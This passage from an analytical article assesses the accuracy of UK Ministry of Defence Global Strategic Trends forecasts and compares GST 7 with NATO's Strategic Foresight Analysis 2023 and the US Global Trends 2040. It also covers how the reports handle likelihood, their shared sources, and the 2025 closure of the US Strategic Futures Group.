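| Russia's population falls by 8–10% | Likely (66–90%) | Wrong: it fell by less than 1%, leaving out Crimea |
| Russia's military recruitment age group shrinks by half | Likely (66–90%) | Close: births nearly halved between 1985 and 1997 |
| OPEC, the oil exporters' group, passes 50% of world oil output | Will (100%) | Wrong: its share was a little over 40% |
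| Russia remains focused on its own affairs | Likely (66–90%) | Wrong: it invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014 |
| Non-state groups acquire weapons of mass effect | Likely (66–90%) | Right: insurgents in Iraq and Islamic State used chemical weapons |
| Tension between India and Pakistan persists | Likely (66–90%) | Right |
| Britain remains one of the world's largest economies | Will (100%) | Right |

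The OPEC claim is the worst miss because its wording expressed certainty, and a certain claim that turns out false gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The Russian population claim scores about 0.61 if "likely" is taken as 78%, the middle of its band. Some "likely" claims should turn out false, and if none did, the authors would have been too cautious.

In two of its correct claims, on Britain's economy and on India and Pakistan, DCDC predicted only that things would stay as they were. It did worse when it gave a figure for a large change, although its estimate for Russian recruits was good. The children who would reach 18 by 2015 had already been born, whereas Russia's total population also depended on future births, deaths and migration.

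These seven claims can't serve as an accuracy score, because the summary contains 116 numbered implications and a different choice of dated claims could make DCDC look better or worse. A fair score would need to cover every testable claim, with the rules for judging them fixed in advance. Even then, some claims would be impossible to settle. For example, DCDC judged that North Korea, Iran and Iraq would develop nuclear weapons before 2015 unless outsiders intervened. North Korea did so, but the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in the month GST 1 appeared, so the condition no longer held.

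DCDC wrote in 2003 that by 2030 AI "may technically allow" fully independent tactical decisions, and that ethical and legal objections were likely. Both claims have held up well. By 2018 some ships already had systems that could shoot down missiles without waiting for a human decision, and campaigners were trying to ban autonomous weapons. Drones that can pick out and attack a target by themselves have since appeared. But GST 1 also lists widespread autonomous decision-making by computers as a possible shock, so the booklet treats the same development as a plausible result of current trends in one part and a low-probability event in another.

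DCDC also expected significant wars between states to become rarer, because democratic norms were widespread and economies depended on each other. It did not define "significant" or give a starting rate, so the number of wars since 2003 cannot show whether it was right. But its reasons have weakened. In *GST 7*, DCDC reported a fall in the number of full democracies and recalled that in 2018 many people still thought the world economy too interconnected for states to risk war. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine showed otherwise. DCDC's expectation that such wars would have greater effects around the world was better founded.

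In GST 1's list of shocks, DCDC suggested that low European defence spending and a split with the United States might let a conventional threat re-emerge by 2030, "perhaps from a resurgent Russia". In the main findings, however, it judged Russia's collapse the greater danger, so a planner who read only those findings would have prepared for a collapse instead of the resurgence that followed.

### Does "we do not predict" answer the test?

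DCDC's standard reply is that it does not make predictions. On its page for GST 4, the Ministry of Defence added that countries could overcome many of the challenges by acting together. A warning may therefore look mistaken afterwards because governments acted on it and averted the problem. This is a fair defence of a warning about water shortages, but it does not explain the error over OPEC's share of the oil market, which did not result from governments acting on GST 1.

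The reply is most convincing for scenarios. If the war in pathway 4 never happens, DCDC will not have been wrong, because it never predicted the war. The reply is less convincing for the early editions, where DCDC gave odds. Parry's comparison with a horse race shows why, since a few hundred results can show whether a bookmaker's odds were any good, even though one result proves little.

DCDC still makes statements that sound like predictions. In *GST 7*, it called predicting the future impossible, yet it used the word "will" in all 22 of its trends. It said, for example, that global trade "will" slow because of geopolitical competition and that inequality "will" increase. The scales in GST 1 and GST 3 assigned the word a level of likelihood, but DCDC's 2024 account of its method does not.

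## How does it differ from NATO and US foresight reports?

The two public reports most like GST 7 are NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (SFA23, published in 2024) and *Global Trends 2040* (March 2021), the seventh edition of the US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* series. Both identify broad forces of change and then add scenarios. The main differences come from who wrote each report and for whom. DCDC is a defence think tank. Allied Command Transformation, based in Norfolk, Virginia, prepares NATO's forces for the future and serves an alliance that now has 32 members. The council is an intelligence body, and it timed its reports to reach each new US administration early.

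| | GST 7 | SFA23 | Global Trends 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | DCDC, UK Ministry of Defence | NATO Allied Command Transformation | US National Intelligence Council |
| Intended reader | Defence planners, other departments, allies | NATO and national defence planners, concept writers, wargamers | Policymakers drafting national security strategy; the public |
| Looks out to | 2055 | 2043 | 2040 |
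| Publication cycle | Irregular; six years after GST 6 | Meant to be every two years | Every four years until 2021 |
| Consultation | Over 10,000 people "engaged" | 800 participants in workshops and other events | Wide, but no total given |
| Likelihood | No probabilities; a chart of perceived uncertainty | One pathway called "most likely", without a figure | Confidence differs by part of the report |
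| Scenarios | Five pathways | Four worlds, one of them explored in detail | Five scenarios |
| Follow-on military documents | *Future Operating Environments 2040* | *Future Operating Environment 2024* | None from the council |

### How the series began

Global Trends is the oldest of the three series. For the first edition, in 1997, the US National Intelligence Council relied mainly on experts inside US intelligence. For the second, it brought in outside specialists, most of them American. For the third, published in 2004, it held six seminars on five continents. By 2021 its contacts ranged from high school students in Washington to environmental groups in South America.

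NATO started later than the UK and has had as much trouble as DCDC in keeping to a timetable. Allied Command Transformation produced *Future Security Environment* in 2007, four years after GST 1, and followed it with the Multiple Futures Project, which looked out to 2030. Strategic Foresight Analyses came out in 2013, 2015 and 2017, but the next did not appear until 2023. The command's leader had revived the work in 2022 and set a two-year cycle, so another edition was due in 2025. The command's report *Allied Foresight Conference 2025* (2025) still described that edition as future work. *NATO Allied Foresight Conference to Turn Future Insight into Alliance Advantage* (2026), its report on the June 2026 conference, announced no new edition.

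### Writing for one government or for many

The command said it produced SFA23 because NATO's members do not automatically share a view of the future. The report was meant to provide a common baseline, so that planners in Norway and Turkey could start from the same assumptions. SFA23 took its description of the present from NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept, which the heads of state and government had already agreed, whereas DCDC has no such text to start from.

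A baseline that every member accepts is useful for joint planning, but it makes some possibilities awkward to explore. SFA23 assumes that the present attitudes of NATO's competitors will endure. The better of its two pathways depends on potential adversaries changing their behaviour, and neither is built around a change inside the alliance. DCDC's GST 7, by contrast, devotes one of its five pathways to an American retreat from international institutions. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AFC 25 report* (2026), a panel at NATO's own foresight conference in October 2025 called the way the United States might change over the next decade a critical blind spot. *Deconstructing the causal layers within NATO* (2026) examines the premises of the NATO series.

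SFA23's method was otherwise close to DCDC's. Research ran from October 2022 to November 2023. The team identified 170 trends with AI-assisted scanning tools, discussed them at workshops from Washington to Riga, and reduced them to seven drivers, including resource scarcity, the "age of AI" and a scramble for shared areas such as space and the seabed. The Voroscope's *NATO's Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024), a contributor's account, adds that a core group of about 20 people commented on successive drafts.

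The council wrote for readers who were further from military planning. It wanted to help an incoming administration write its national security strategy, but it did not recommend policies. Like DCDC, it said its report was not official policy. It also said the report was not the coordinated view of the US intelligence agencies, although officers from several of them had reviewed drafts or written parts of it.

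### From trends to forces

NATO has the most formal process for turning trends into military plans. SFA23 describes the broad trends, and the Future Operating Environment study then covers the battlespace, the actors and the character of warfare over the next 20 years. NATO Allied Command Transformation introduced that study as a contribution to the NATO Defence Planning Process, through which the alliance sets targets for the forces each member should provide. A newer Future Force Study extends this work to force design.

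A formal route for foresight to reach decision-makers does not guarantee that they use it. According to the *AFC 25 report*, for example, NATO had watched drones spread for years but was still unprepared for the scale and speed of their use in Ukraine. Bressan (2025), in *What foresight does NATO need?*, recommended that NATO invest in understanding where foresight had succeeded and how it was linked to decisions, which suggests that NATO lacks a good record of its effects.

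In the United States, a different organisation writes the military document. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published *Joint Operating Environment 2035* in 2016 to guide the development of new military concepts. It describes six contexts for future conflict, including a contest for cyberspace and threats to US territory, so it is closer to *Future Operating Environments 2040* than to GST 7. DCDC and its successor produced the two British documents, which made it easier to use the same scenarios in both.

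### Three ways to handle likelihood

DCDC did not rank its five pathways, but NATO's team ranked its scenarios. The team built them by combining different levels of disruption in the world with different levels of international cooperation, and discarded the scenario with low disruption and high cooperation as improbable. It chose to study "pervasive competition", which has high disruption and low cooperation, in detail, and called it the "most likely and most demanding" pathway for the alliance.

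Those are separate reasons for studying a scenario. A planner may need to prepare for a very demanding future even if it has only a 10% chance, and may safely do little about a likely one that would require nothing new from the armed forces. The team had also selected its trends with the most demanding outcomes in mind, so it is unsurprising that a harsh scenario ranked highest. Its other evidence was the opinion of workshop participants, who were consistently negative about the short and medium term. They were consulted during the first two years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the study looks ahead to 2043.

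NATO's choice makes practical decisions easier, such as how many air defence batteries to buy, because planners have one future to prepare for, where DCDC offers five. But they may stop considering the others. Speakers at the close of the 2025 conference warned that NATO was already concentrating too heavily on one scenario, large-scale conventional war.

The council expressed reasonable confidence in its projections for demographics, the environment, economics and technology, where it had data. It was less certain about how societies and states would respond, because that depends on human choices, and it offered its scenarios only as possibilities. GST 1's record supports this distinction, since DCDC forecast the number of future Russian recruits more accurately than Russian foreign policy. Readers of the council's report still have no percentages to check against outcomes, but they can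 see which parts deserve more trust.

### The three reports on US-China rivalry

In the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, the authors committed themselves to the importance of the rivalry. They wrote that the United States and China will have the greatest influence on world affairs, and that their rivalry will affect most areas and strain existing alliances. They left the result open. The five futures in the National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* are:

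- *Renaissance of Democracies*, in which the United States leads a democratic revival
- *A World Adrift*, in which China is the leading state but does not dominate the world
- *Competitive Coexistence*, in which both countries prosper and compete
- *Separate Silos*, in which globalisation breaks down and countries shelter in blocs
- *Tragedy and Mobilization*, in which environmental disaster sets off revolutionary change from below

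The rivalry shapes the first three. In the last two it matters less, because both countries are struggling with larger problems.

NATO's report focuses more on what China might do to the alliance than on which country will come out ahead. It predicts lasting competition and a shift towards rival economic blocs. It also predicts some continued cooperation, but calls a broadly cooperative world unlikely while Russia continues its war in Ukraine.

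DCDC took a position between the two. GST 7 states that competition between powers will become more common and slow global trade. Its pathways leave open whether the current order survives, China gains influence as the United States withdraws, or the world fragments.

The difference matters to a planner deciding whether British equipment can depend on Chinese components. SFA23 and DCDC's trend on trade both point towards separate supply chains, though DCDC is less certain how far the separation will go. But in the National Intelligence Council's *Competitive Coexistence* scenario, the United States and China have restored a robust trading relationship by 2040, and the risk of a major war is low. The tariffs of April 2025 do not rule that future out, because the scenario already included a long trade war, with recovery starting only in the late 2020s.

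### Why agreement between the reports proves little

All three teams expected more competition between major powers, more strain from climate change and a larger role for technology. The teams had been consulting one another for years, so their agreement does not count as three separate confirmations.

DCDC presented its work to a NATO workshop in 2016. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* thanks DCDC as a foresight partner in its acknowledgements, and NATO's SFA23 lists both that report and GST 6 in its bibliography. In June 2023 Maria Langan-Riekhof, director of the council's Strategic Futures Group, opened the last SFA23 workshop with a talk based on Global Trends, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. DCDC later named NATO and US practitioners among those it had worked with on GST 7.

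The reports also drew on some of the same outside experts. RAND and Chatham House supplied commissioned research for both GST 7 and Global Trends 2040, though RAND's European arm did the British work. GST 7 and SFA23 both acknowledge Klaus Dodds, a geopolitics specialist. SFA23 also lists Mathew Burrows, the main author of earlier Global Trends editions, as a contributor. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures helped the British and American teams, and SFA23 cites its work.

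Agreement between the three reports is stronger evidence if the teams worked independently. Suppose a team is twice as likely to report a trend if it is real as if it is not, and a reader starts by giving the trend a 50% chance of being real. One report raises that probability to 67%. Three fully independent reports raise it to 89% (odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1). If all three teams took the claim from the same paper, the probability stays at 67%, because the second and third reports add no evidence. The real figure for any given trend is somewhere between the two, and nobody outside the teams can tell where without tracing the claim to its sources.

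Agreement from outside this network would be stronger evidence. Panellists at the 2025 NATO conference argued that Russia's government also expects a world with several centres of power. This is still imperfect confirmation, because Russia's government wants that outcome.

### The end of the US series

Global Trends 2040 is likely to remain the latest edition for some time. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the council. According to ODNI's fact sheet, Gabbard was eliminating the Strategic Futures Group, whose main job was to write Global Trends. The council survived and moved to ODNI's main campus.

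ODNI's stated reasons for closing the group were political bias and poor analysis. It accused the group of pushing "a partisan political agenda" and said that Gabbard's team had found that a draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards. Cost seems to have mattered less, since ODNI put a figure on the savings from several other cuts, such as $40 million a year from merging the National Intelligence University into another institution, but gave none for closing the group.

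The fact sheet does not quote the draft or identify the standards it allegedly broke, so outsiders cannot test the accusation. ODNI also complained that the draft's agenda ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities. That is weak evidence of bad analysis, because a sound forecast may well be unwelcome to the government that receives it, and the US intelligence agencies' own standards require their work to be independent of political considerations.

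Former officials gave the *New York Times* a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said that material on the threat of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst who had served on the council, objected to the loss of a finished draft and the staff who wrote it. He pointed out that earlier editions had raised the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. Those successes are a reason to keep the series, but they do not show whether the 2025 draft was good.

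ODNI has not reversed the decision, and its undated list of achievements includes the elimination of "politicized offices". It still publishes its yearly threat assessment, most recently in March 2026, as it announced in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). That assessment deals mainly with current dangers and does not replace a twenty-year study. The most recent US counterpart to GST 7 was written before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
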